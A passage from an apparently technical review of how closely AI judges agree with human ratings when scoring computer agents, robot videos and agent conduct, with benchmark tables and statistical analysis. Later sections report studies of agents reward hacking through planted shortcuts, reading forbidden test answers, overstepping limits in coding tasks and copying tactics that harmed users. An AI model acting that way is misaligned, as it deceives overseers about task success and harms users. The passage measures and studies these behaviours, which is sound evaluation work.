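| Does it complete the sub-goal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

With maximum reasoning, the model is close to people on completion and far behind them on progress and feasibility. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues count a label only if the judge got the previous ones right, in the order sub-goal, feasibility, progress and completion. The completion score of 94.3 therefore leaves out many of the steps where the judge made errors.

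A simpler measure still supports the same conclusion. At the end of a trajectory, the judge had the correct status for 94.1% of sub-goals, compared with 95.6% for people. The judge is much more accurate at identifying what an agent finished than which steps helped.

The feasibility score is low because the judge labelled only 5.1% of cases impossible, a third as often as people did. Even if all of those labels were correct, its macro-F1 could not have been much above 72. The actual score of 61.9 implies that it identified only about a fifth of the cases that people considered infeasible. A judge like this will treat an agent stuck on an impossible sub-goal as simply failing.

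More reasoning made this problem worse. Without reasoning, Sol labelled 9.7% of cases infeasible, closer to the human figure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads the model to overestimate what is feasible.

Reasoning greatly improved completion scores, and most of the gain came at the lower settings. Sol's score rose from 67.8 with no reasoning to 86.8 at the low setting and 91.3 at medium. Its progress score fell from 69.5 with no reasoning to 65.2 at the low setting, and exceeded 69.5 only at the high setting.

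Reasoning also greatly improved the judgements of the smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna. At maximum effort, Luna scored 93.3 on completion, a point below Sol, and judging all 305 tasks cost about $15 instead of $250. It scored only 52.8 on progress, so Luna is a reasonable way to save money when identifying which sub-goals an agent completed, but not when rewarding individual steps.

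## Agreement on robot behaviour

Judges of robots mostly have to recognise progress, which GPT-5.6 did poorly in computer tasks. They also have less evidence than judges of computer agents, because a robot leaves video from one or more cameras instead of a list of actions and screens full of text. Whether the robot did well can depend on a detail such as whether a lid touched a bowl.

A vision-language model that judges a robot receives the instruction, such as "Pour the nuts from the red cup onto the plate", and some frames of the video. It can give a verdict or a grade for the whole attempt, and it can also estimate, as a number for each frame, how much of the task is complete. The per-frame numbers can be used as rewards during an attempt as well as at the end. To get one score for the attempt, researchers take the last frame's number or add up the numbers for all frames.

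### Three ways to build a progress judge

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three judges that estimate progress frame by frame, each built in a different way.

GVL uses a general model without further training. It samples frames from the video, shuffles them, and prompts the model to analyse each frame and estimate how complete the task is. It then puts the estimates in the frames' original order to produce a progress curve. The frames are shuffled because a model that receives them in order can simply give each one a higher number than the last. Tian and colleagues ran GVL on GPT-5.

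ReWiND trains a much smaller network on videos of successful demonstrations. Nobody has to rate these videos, because the method assumes that progress rises evenly with time. In a video of T frames, frame t has the target t/T, so the middle frame always has the target 0.5, whatever the robot is doing in it. ReWiND also makes artificial failures out of the successes, for example by playing part of a video backwards. In the version that Tian and colleagues trained, every frame of an artificial failure has the target 0, and training minimises

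loss = Σₜ (rₜ − t/T)² + Σₜ (rₜ⁻)²

where rₜ is the network's score for frame t of the real video and rₜ⁻ is its score for frame t of the artificial failure.

Dopamine fine-tunes a vision-language model to compare two moments. The model receives pictures of the start, the goal, and a "before" and an "after" state, and returns a hop H between −1 and 1. A positive hop covers a share of the distance that remains, and a negative hop loses a share of the progress already made. If progress so far is p, then:

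new progress = p + H × (1 − p), if H is positive

new progress = p + H × p, if H is negative

If a robot is halfway through a task and the model returns a hop of 0.5, progress rises to 0.75. If the robot then knocks something over and the model returns −0.5, progress falls to 0.375. The training labels start from keyframes that people marked in the videos, but the progress values come from a rule.

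None of the three methods learns from people's ratings of how well a robot did.

### A clock gets a perfect score

Researchers usually test such judges with value-order correlation. They take a video of an expert doing the task, rank the frames by predicted progress, and correlate that ranking with the frames' chronological order. A value of 1 means predicted progress rose throughout, 0 means it had no relation to time, and −1 means it fell throughout. Some studies correlate the predicted values instead of their ranks.

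Value-order correlation checks only whether later frames score higher, and involves no human rating of the robot's behaviour. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) included a control that ignored the video and reported the share of time that had passed. It scored 1.000, higher than any of the 27 judges they tested.

A judge with a high value-order correlation can therefore miss collisions and spills. Expert videos contain few of them, so the test rarely covers them. A collision also doesn't usually stop the robot from moving towards its goal. Tian and colleagues filmed their own two-armed robot after telling it to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot lifted the lid and carried it towards the table, but the lid hit the bowl. All three judges' scores kept rising during the collision, although the robot had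 broken an explicit instruction. In a second video, a robot pouring nuts spilled some outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The measure can also penalise correct judgements. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that if a judge lowers its score when a robot makes a mistake, its scores no longer follow the order of the frames, so its correlation drops.

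### Ranking attempts the way people do

Tian and colleagues replaced frame order with human scores from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at many sites. An evaluator writes an instruction, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy produced it.

The judge's score for an attempt was the sum of its per-frame scores. Tian and colleagues measured ordering accuracy on pairs of attempts at the same task, counting a tie as an error.

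They sorted the tasks into seven types of increasing complexity: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using tools. Even on picking and placing, the simplest type, the three judges had an ordering accuracy of only 0.72 to 0.77, getting about one pair in four wrong. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.6s for reorienting and pouring. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard with an eraser, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, not far above chance.

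Some of this decline may come from the human scores. Two people might well agree less about how well a robot wiped a whiteboard than about whether it put a block in a bowl. Only one evaluator scored each attempt, so the judges' ordering accuracy can't be compared with a second person's. Adding up per-frame scores could also cause errors, because a slow attempt would collect more points than a fast one for the same progress if it contributed more frames.

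Tian and colleagues conclude that the judges systematically reward behaviour that people would reject. The ordering test alone can't establish this, because a judge that scored good attempts too low would also put pairs in the wrong order. The evidence that the judges are too lenient comes from the videos of the lid and the nuts, which Tian and colleagues chose as illustrations.

### Would more failures in the training data help?

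Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failure data. Failed attempts take up robot time and can break things, and teams that train robots by imitation usually filter them out. ReWiND's artificial failures, made by playing videos backwards, are a poor substitute because a dropped cup doesn't look like a lifted cup in reverse. Dopamine's labels favour behaviour that gets closer to the goal, even if it is careless. GVL relies on whatever standards GPT-5 learned in general training. Tian and colleagues found that showing GVL videos of real failures improved its ordering, which supports their explanation.

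One objection is that models like GPT-5 have already learned from a lot of internet footage of accidents and failures. Tian and colleagues reply that this footage doesn't show robots and doesn't come with human ratings of which behaviour to penalise. That is plausible, but it would narrow the claim to a lack of rated failures, and unrated footage of robots dropping things might not help much.

Another objection is that the judges rely on cameras, which don't record force, touch or sound, and these can determine whether a robot handled something well. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these behaviours accurately without such signals. This is a good answer for the lid and the nuts, where the mistake is visible. It is weaker for the RoboArena scores if the evaluators were standing next to the robot, where they could hear a collision or look from another angle.

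Liang, Lin and colleagues tested judges on the same moments filmed from a good camera view and from one that hid part of the evidence. Nearly every judge did worse with the poor view. Extra cameras helped the judges that could process each camera's video separately. None of the judges had a way to report that the view was inadequate, and when no view showed the task, most judges that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

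### RoboRewardBench and its manufactured failures

Two other projects trained judges on failures, so they provide a more direct test of the explanation. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, released both a pair of trained judges and a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A judge watches the whole video and grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The error measure is the mean absolute error:

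mean absolute error = average of |judge's grade − reference grade|

If the five grades were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, and one that guessed at random would have an error of 1.6.

The grades for 1,000 episodes from RoboArena are the evaluators' scores converted to five levels. The other episodes come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations that nearly all succeed, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They cut some videos short. For others, they had language models write a new instruction that the robot fulfilled only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. A vision-language model filtered out bad examples, a human annotator checked the remaining grades, and Lee and colleagues dropped the examples whose grades were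 not justified.

People therefore chose the grades for RoboArena, but only accepted or rejected proposed grades for the rest. Someone who would have given a 3 may accept a proposed 4, and dropping disputed examples removes some of the hardest ones. Both effects probably make agreement look higher than it would be with independent human grades.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, whose errors ranged from 0.665 to 1.607. The table shows a selection.

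| Rank | Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
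| 21 | Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 8B, beat much larger general models. Its training set contained about 45,000 graded episodes from the same sources as the benchmark, with failures manufactured in the same way but different task descriptions. Training on such failures seems to explain most of its lead. Fine-tuning cut the model's error from 0.894 to 0.660 on the Open X-Embodiment episodes, but it cut the error only from 0.847 to 0.768 on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL 8B beat both GPT-5 models on RoboArena.

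The overall figure doesn't show this because it is an average over data sources, not episodes. RoboArena provides more than a third of the episodes but, based on the published numbers, has a weight of only about 5% in that average.

Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without the manufactured failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena fell slightly, to 0.797. They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one robot platform, are too narrow to train a general judge. That may be right, but the result also shows that manufactured failures did not measurably improve the model's judgement of real ones. This fits Tian and colleagues' argument that judges need real failures.

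No model was accurate on every data source. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one source and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot, which is higher than the error from always answering 3 would be if the grades were evenly spread.

### Learning from comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on more than a million videos, including many real failures. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, so the judge learns per-frame progress only from successful videos. It also learns to pick the better of two videos, from pairs that include success and failure, the right task and the wrong task, and normal and rewound video.

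The team tested it on 976 new videos from three institutions, sorted into failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. They measured ranking with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

If the reference has no ties and predicted ties count as half correct, ordering accuracy is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.64 corresponds to an accuracy of 82%.

| Judge | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
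|---|---|---|
| GVL, on GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Dopamine 2.0 8B, without a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

ReWiND's predictions rose somewhat over time, but it ranked attempts no better than chance. Dopamine's result may understate what it can do, because it is designed to use a picture of the goal.

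Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then tested Robometer with parts of its training removed. With progress labels alone, its tau was 0.31. Adding video comparisons, but no real failures, raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Real failures helped, as Tian and colleagues would predict, but learning to compare videos helped more. Value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so a team that relied on it would have seen almost no difference between the weakest and strongest versions by tau.

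Robometer also did best at detecting failures in 100 attempts by a robot arm, of which 70 had failed. Its average F1 over seven tasks was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. These scores must also reflect how well a judge recognises successes. If they were ordinary F1 scores for failures, flagging every attempt as a failure would give about 0.82, yet VLAC, a judge that flagged most attempts, scored only 0.16. The scores therefore aren't comparable with F1 figures from other studies.

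### Judges newer than GPT-5

*RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) compared a specialised judge of the same name with several of the latest general models. The judge has 27 billion parameters and returns a probability of success, which it calculates from how probable the model makes the word "true" relative to "false" and then rescales. Chen tested it on three sets of videos. For the first two, the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it rejects. For the third, it gives ordinary accuracy.

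| Judge | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm (268) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (459) | Community videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |
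| Robometer | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | not given |

RoboJev's training helped on the SO-101 arm, where it had been trained on six of the eight tasks. On the other two tasks, it scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.25% with fewer frames. On unfamiliar labs and robots, RoboJev did no better than its base model. These results give little reason to prefer a specialised judge for a new robot. The general models might have done even better with all ten frames.

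Robometer scored low partly because of the cut-off. On the unfamiliar robots, its ordering accuracy was 82%, but applying a cut-off of 0.5 to its outputs gave verdicts only 10 points better than guessing.

The community figures apply only to clear cases. One person labelled 200 videos, and Chen excluded the 65 in which that person found the outcome unclear. Chen labelled about 10,000 of RoboJev's roughly 53,000 training episodes with verdicts that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't contradict. RoboJev may therefore have learned mistakes that these models share.

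### Noticing when something goes wrong

A final verdict on a robot's attempt is easier to get right than a running score that falls when the robot loses progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested both on RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks. They listed what each task required, and human annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot met a requirement, failed at it or undid it. A rule was then used to weight these marks and turn them into a reference score over time.

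In the table, tau measures how well a judge's final scores rank attempts at the same task. The F1 for falls measures how well the judge detects the one-second steps in which the reference score drops.

| Judge | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.305 |
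| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL, on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Dopamine 8B | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The newest general models ranked finished attempts better than the specialised judges did. The attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice. This is much better than GPT-5 mini's poor ranking in the Robometer study, but that result was partly due to the GVL method. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a tau of 0.601 when it received the frames in order and only 0.271 through GVL. GVL's low scores in Tian and colleagues' test may therefore understate how well GPT-5 could have done with a different prompt.

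All the judges were poor at detecting falls. GPT-6.1 Sol missed about three quarters of them, although 74% of its reports of falls were correct. When it compared two frames at a time instead of judging the whole sequence, it caught 36% of falls, but only a third of its reports were correct.

The kind of mistake also mattered. General models noticed drops and failed releases far more often than they reported falls in score overall, but they barely beat that overall rate when an object was put in the wrong place. A robot that neatly puts a cup on the wrong shelf looks successful to anyone who doesn't check the instruction, whereas a drop is visibly a setback. Judges may not lower their scores even when a setback is obvious. In one video, a robot returning books knocked over the whole shelf, and the reference score fell to zero. Of the nine judges whose scores Liang, Lin and colleagues plotted,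 only five lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

Wang, Niu and colleagues built ReSTEP, a benchmark for errors and recovery. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 16 hours in total, of one type of robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. Errors occur in 263 of the recordings. A formula turns the annotations into a progress target that rises steadily within a stage, falls at the same rate during an error (but never below zero), and then rises again. If progress stands at 0.40 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame, a 50-frame error lowers it to 0.30.

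The size of the fall therefore depends on how long the error lasts, not on how bad it is. Dropping a bottle produces the same fall as closing the gripper on air for the same length of time, though few people would consider the two equally serious. A judge that matches these targets agrees with people about when an error happened, but its rating of how much the error matters matches a formula rather than human judgement.

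REMORA, the judge that Wang, Niu and colleagues trained on this data, keeps a memory of earlier frames. On the parcel task, its average error was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.018 for SARM, an earlier judge trained on the same targets. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test set contained a mistake, so this result is very little evidence of how well either judge scores mistakes. The bottle task is more informative because 25 of its 120 test recordings contained mistakes. On that task, REMORA's average error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035, but SARM ranked the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959.

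These errors are much smaller than those of the general judges, but REMORA and SARM had been trained on the same two tasks and formula. Wang, Niu and colleagues didn't test any general-purpose model. Every recording also ends in success, so ReSTEP can't show whether a judge recognises a mistake that the robot never repairs.

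## Agreement on whether behaviour was appropriate, ethical or honest

A robot can complete its task and still behave in a way people dislike, for example by driving between two people who are talking. A coding agent can reach its target score by cheating. The final state does not show whether such behaviour was acceptable, so researchers can only compare a judge's verdict with people's opinions, and people apply different norms. Judges had trouble with this kind of question even on ordinary web tasks, where their precision on AgentRewardBench's side-effect labels never exceeded 14.1%.

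### Early tests on robots and text games

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three studies of how people judge robots, using language models in place of the participants. The original studies had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

In one study, people had watched 16 videos in which, for example, a robot knocked a box off a table or broke a social norm, and had rated six ways the robot could respond from 1 to 5: apologising, explaining why it acted that way, saying what was happening, saying what it would do next, asking for help, or carrying on without comment. The models read a short description of each video and rated the same responses on the same scale.

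The other two studies used short descriptions of behaviour, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. People rated how desirable, intentional and surprising each behaviour was. The first study covered behaviours that people judge similarly whether a robot or a human performs them. In the second, people's judgements depended on who performed the behaviour, so the models had to predict the difference between its ratings for robots and for humans.

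The table gives the average rank correlation between each model's ratings and people's. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | How the robot should respond | Rating the behaviour | Robot-human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

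GPT-4's correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 are high, and memorised answers probably don't explain them. The first study's data were not yet public, and GPT-4 still reached 0.81 on reworded descriptions from the second study.

However, GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people did. Its ratings of whether the robot should say what was happening had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. But its scores for this response, and for saying what the robot would do next, were on average 1.8 points higher on the five-point scale. Like ordering accuracy, a rank correlation doesn't measure this difference, but it matters when a cut-off is used to turn ratings into verdicts. If a rating of 4 counted as approval, GPT-4 would approve many responses that people had rated between 1 and 3.

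GPT-4 also rated robot behaviour as more desirable than people did, by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The behaviours it rated higher than people did included a robot opening a door and knocking out a fleeing burglar, and a robot tutor giving a student an A, which let her pass the semester.

In the last study, the models tended to give a behaviour the same score whoever performed it. GPT-4's judgements of how much more or less intentional a behaviour seemed when a robot did it correlated moderately with people's (0.64), but there was almost no correlation for desirability (0.20) or surprise (0.03). Noise in the human data may partly explain the weak correlations, because each target is the difference between two groups' average ratings, and both averages have sampling error. Even an excellent judge would therefore have a correlation below 1.

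Wachowiak and colleagues then gave a version of GPT-4 with vision about eight frames from each video and a transcript of the dialogue. Its average correlation with people fell to 0.57, and it described only half of the videos correctly. In one, it mistook an empty box for a successful grasp. In another, it missed that the robot had forced people to step aside, so it could not penalise the robot for being rude.

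The video result is probably out of date, because recent general models rank robot videos much better than earlier ones did. The failure to distinguish robots from humans occurred on written descriptions, so better vision wouldn't fix it.

In an even earlier test, Alexander Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* They had GPT-4 label the scenes for harmful acts such as deception and physical harm, and reported that its labels matched experts' reference labels better than crowdworkers' labels did.

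This task was easier than judging a robot because the text of a game usually describes what an action did and to whom, so the judge doesn't have to work it out from images. Whether a character deceived someone is also a narrower question than whether the deception was wrong. GPT-4 matched the experts' labels better than crowdworkers did, but other people may not share the experts' standard.

### Two judges can share a mistake

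Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes run a second judge and report how often the two judges agree. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) did this in *BAITBENCH*. They gave AI agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on the public test data but is useless on a hidden test set. In one task, the same entities (such as users or devices) appear in both the training data and the public test data, so the agent can look up an entity's typical value in the training data instead of learning to predict it.

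Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified each of 1,258 runs as reward hacking or not. A run counted as reward hacking if the submitted solution got a high score without achieving the task's purpose. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% and with Claude on 93.5%.

This shows that different models reach similar verdicts, but not that the verdicts are right. The judges all received the same prompt, which named the shortcut planted in each type of task, and the same evidence, including each solution's score on the hidden test. They could therefore easily agree with each other even if people would have judged the behaviour differently.

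Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels from annotators who couldn't see the judges' verdicts. The researchers deliberately focused on difficult runs. After they removed runs that a person or a judge had called unclear, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them (76%).

The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, or 92%, which is close to their rate on the full set. On 5 of those 23, the human label contradicted both. If two judges each match people 76% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they should agree on 0.76² + 0.24² = 64% of cases, or 16 out of 25. These two agreed far more often, so they mostly disagreed with the human labels on the same runs. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but a second judge can't settle that either.

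Disagreement between two judges limits how often they can match human labels on average. When they give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on a run, exactly one of them matches the human label, so if they disagree on a share d of runs, their average agreement with people can't exceed 1 − d/2. The two BaitBench judges disagreed on 6.4% of runs, which makes their limit 96.8%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee high agreement with people, because two judges that agree on every run could both be wrong on every run.

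Agreement between LLM judges can also understate how well a judge agrees with people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, though these are single replies rather than long trajectories. A Gemini judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, but only 0.70 with a Qwen judge and 0.51 with a Kimi judge. Of the three judges, Kimi agreed least with people, at 0.56. A majority vote of all three had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than Gemini alone.

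### What 25 cases can show

A sample of 25 leaves a lot of uncertainty. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard interval (Wilson's) is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 19 out of 25, the centre is 0.725 and the half-width is 0.160, so the interval runs from 57% to 89%. The judge could be only a little better than a coin toss, or could agree with people about as often as people agree with each other in many studies. A judge that got 23 out of 25 would have an interval from 75% to 98%, which overlaps with the first, so a gap of four cases is weak evidence that one judge is better. Estimating a true rate near 76% to within 5 points would take about 280 cases.

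The interval also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the runs people want to know about. The BaitBench cases weren't, so the interval applies at best to similarly difficult runs. If a judge matches people on 98% of easy runs and 76% of hard ones, and a tenth of all runs are hard, its overall agreement is 95.8%, but a sample of only hard runs would put it at about 76%. Estimating the overall figure requires labelling some easy runs as well and weighting the two groups by how common they are.

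Picking runs on which two judges disagree lowers their measured agreement with human labels, even if both judges are excellent. Exactly one of them matches the human label on each of these runs, so they average 50%. But this explains little of the BaitBench result, because only two of the 25 usable cases were disagreements. Prasad and colleagues treat the exercise as an audit of difficult cases and don't offer 76% as an estimate of the judges' accuracy.

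Repeating the same comparisons doesn't make up for having only a few. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a simulated home that chooses its own goals to suit a given personality, such as one that cares most about keeping the house in order. A GPT-5 judge scores how well the agent's behaviour serves seven values, including pleasure, achievement and care for the surroundings. To check the judge, they had 13 participants compare pairs of trajectories and choose which better served each value and which was better overall.

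The study used 20 comparisons, each repeated five times. Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation between the judge's scores and people's choices as strong, but they give no coefficient. If the judge had agreed with the participants on 16 of the 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate would run from 58% to 92%. Treating the repetitions as 100 separate cases would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%, but that would be misleading, because having five people compare the same pair gives more information about that pair without showing how the judge would do on a different one.

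Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a judge favours its own model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that write software tools and reuse them later. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each agent had acted unsafely in 25 test cases. The agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest unsafe rate, 56%, while the next-best agents had 60%, a difference of one case.

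In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past successes and failures, then tested whether they would copy tactics that had worked before but harmed the user or the business, such as refunding customers who hadn't asked for a refund. This time both a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses, and the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro was judged the most prone to this behaviour. Neither result shows much sign of favouritism, but neither is large enough to rule it out.

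BaitBench is a better test because it has many more runs. Prasad and colleagues compared how the Claude and GPT judges differed on agents from their own families with how they differed on other agents. The estimated effects were −0.8 points for Claude and +2.5 points for GPT, and both intervals included zero.

### Rare violations

Even a larger sample may contain very few violations, in which case raw agreement is not very informative. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. The kappa between its Gemini 3 Flash judge and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, 0.37 for following instructions, −0.01 for changes to the system's settings and −0.02 for exhausting the system's resources.

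*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of these violations, which makes chance agreement so high that a few disagreements push kappa below zero.

A judge can agree with people on almost every run and still miss every violation. If people find two violations in 100 runs and the judge also reports two, but on different runs, they agree on 96 runs. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is −0.02. The judge missed both violations and flagged two runs that had none. More generally, a negative kappa on yes-or-no labels means that the judge flagged runs with violations less often than it flagged the other runs. With so few violations, this could be bad luck, and the remedy is to collect more of them and report the share that the judge catches.

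A similar problem affects *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which a language model annotated how research agents reasoned. Three experts reviewed its annotations on 25 of the 626 recorded runs. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. According to the paper, this suggests that the model's annotations are about as good as the experts' agreement allows.

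But the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.067, because nearly all their labels were "correct". If each expert was marking the model's annotations as correct or incorrect, as this suggests, the model was almost certain to agree with the experts more than they agreed with each other. Two experts who each accept 95.7% of the annotations and object independently will agree with each other 0.957² + 0.043² = 91.8% of the time. The actual 92.6% is barely higher, so the experts mostly objected to different annotations. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the model can find the reasoning errors that experts would find.

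### When people disagree about the norm

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both judge-human and human-human agreement for single chatbot responses. Two of six annotators judged whether each of 90 responses committed a particular violation. The annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). With 90 responses, the interval around the human figure runs from about 81% to 94%, so the judge may well agree with people as often as they agree with each other, but its agreement could also be several points lower.

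An overall kappa can hide large differences between norms. In the psychosis study, the jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished. Embellishment is more open to interpretation than a missing referral, which is easy to spot.

Combining human ratings into an average or a consensus removes this disagreement from the data. Suppose that half the people who watch a robot apologise give the apology a 1 out of 5, because they find it irritating, and the other half give it a 5. The average is 3. A judge that answers 3 matches the average exactly, yet it is two points away from every single person. In general:

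average squared distance from the raters = (judge's score − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

Comparing a judge with the average rating measures only the first term. In this example, the first term is 0 and the second is 4. If everyone had given the apology a 3, the second term would also be 0, but the judge's agreement with the average would be the same.

A judge's correlation with people also looks stronger when their ratings are averaged, because individual quirks cancel out over a large group. GPT-4's correlation of 0.82 with people's views on how a robot should respond doesn't mean that it could predict what a particular user would want. Wachowiak and colleagues don't report how well one participant's ratings predict the average of the others, which would be the natural comparison. They do point out that a model gives a single answer, whereas answers vary within a group of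 people.

Disagreement sometimes comes from how the behaviour is defined. The BaitBench judges agreed least on a task in which the correct answers were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% for long. Claude labelled 11.7% of these runs as reward hacking and GPT-5.4 labelled 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges tolerating different amounts of noise.

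Agents often read the answers in the public test data and used them to choose between models, although their instructions forbade it. Under the judges' prompt, this counted as reward hacking only if it showed up in the submitted solution. Someone who thinks that breaking the rule was dishonest in itself would reject many of the resulting verdicts, even if both judges had followed their prompt perfectly.

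One way to deal with such differences is to score what happened separately from how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues do this for their household agent:

total value = Σᵢ wᵢ × gainᵢ

Here gainᵢ is the judge's score for how much the trajectory served value i, and wᵢ is how much the given personality cares about that value. Suppose an afternoon of cleaning scores 6 for care of the home and 2 for pleasure. It is worth 5.2 to someone who weights the two at 0.8 and 0.2, but 2.8 to someone with the opposite weights. The judge doesn't have to decide whose weights are right, but it still has to score the gains in a way that both people would accept. That is harder for a value as open to interpretation as "enrichment", one of the seven, than for bodily comfort.

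## How wording, rubrics and inputs change the verdict

Two judges running on the same model can give opposite verdicts on the same trajectory, because the verdict also depends on the prompt's question, the criteria for a pass and the evidence supplied. Studies often change several of these at once. For example, WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge and the Universal Verifier all receive different evidence, and only the Universal Verifier uses a rubric. When one of these judges outperforms another, the comparison alone can't show which difference was responsible.

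### How the Universal Verifier writes and applies a rubric

One of the tasks that Rosset and colleagues use as an example is to buy, on Amazon, the men's face wash that GQ or Men's Health rates best. The Universal Verifier judges an attempt in these steps:

1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing the trajectory. Its criteria include identifying the product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase up to the point of payment but no further.
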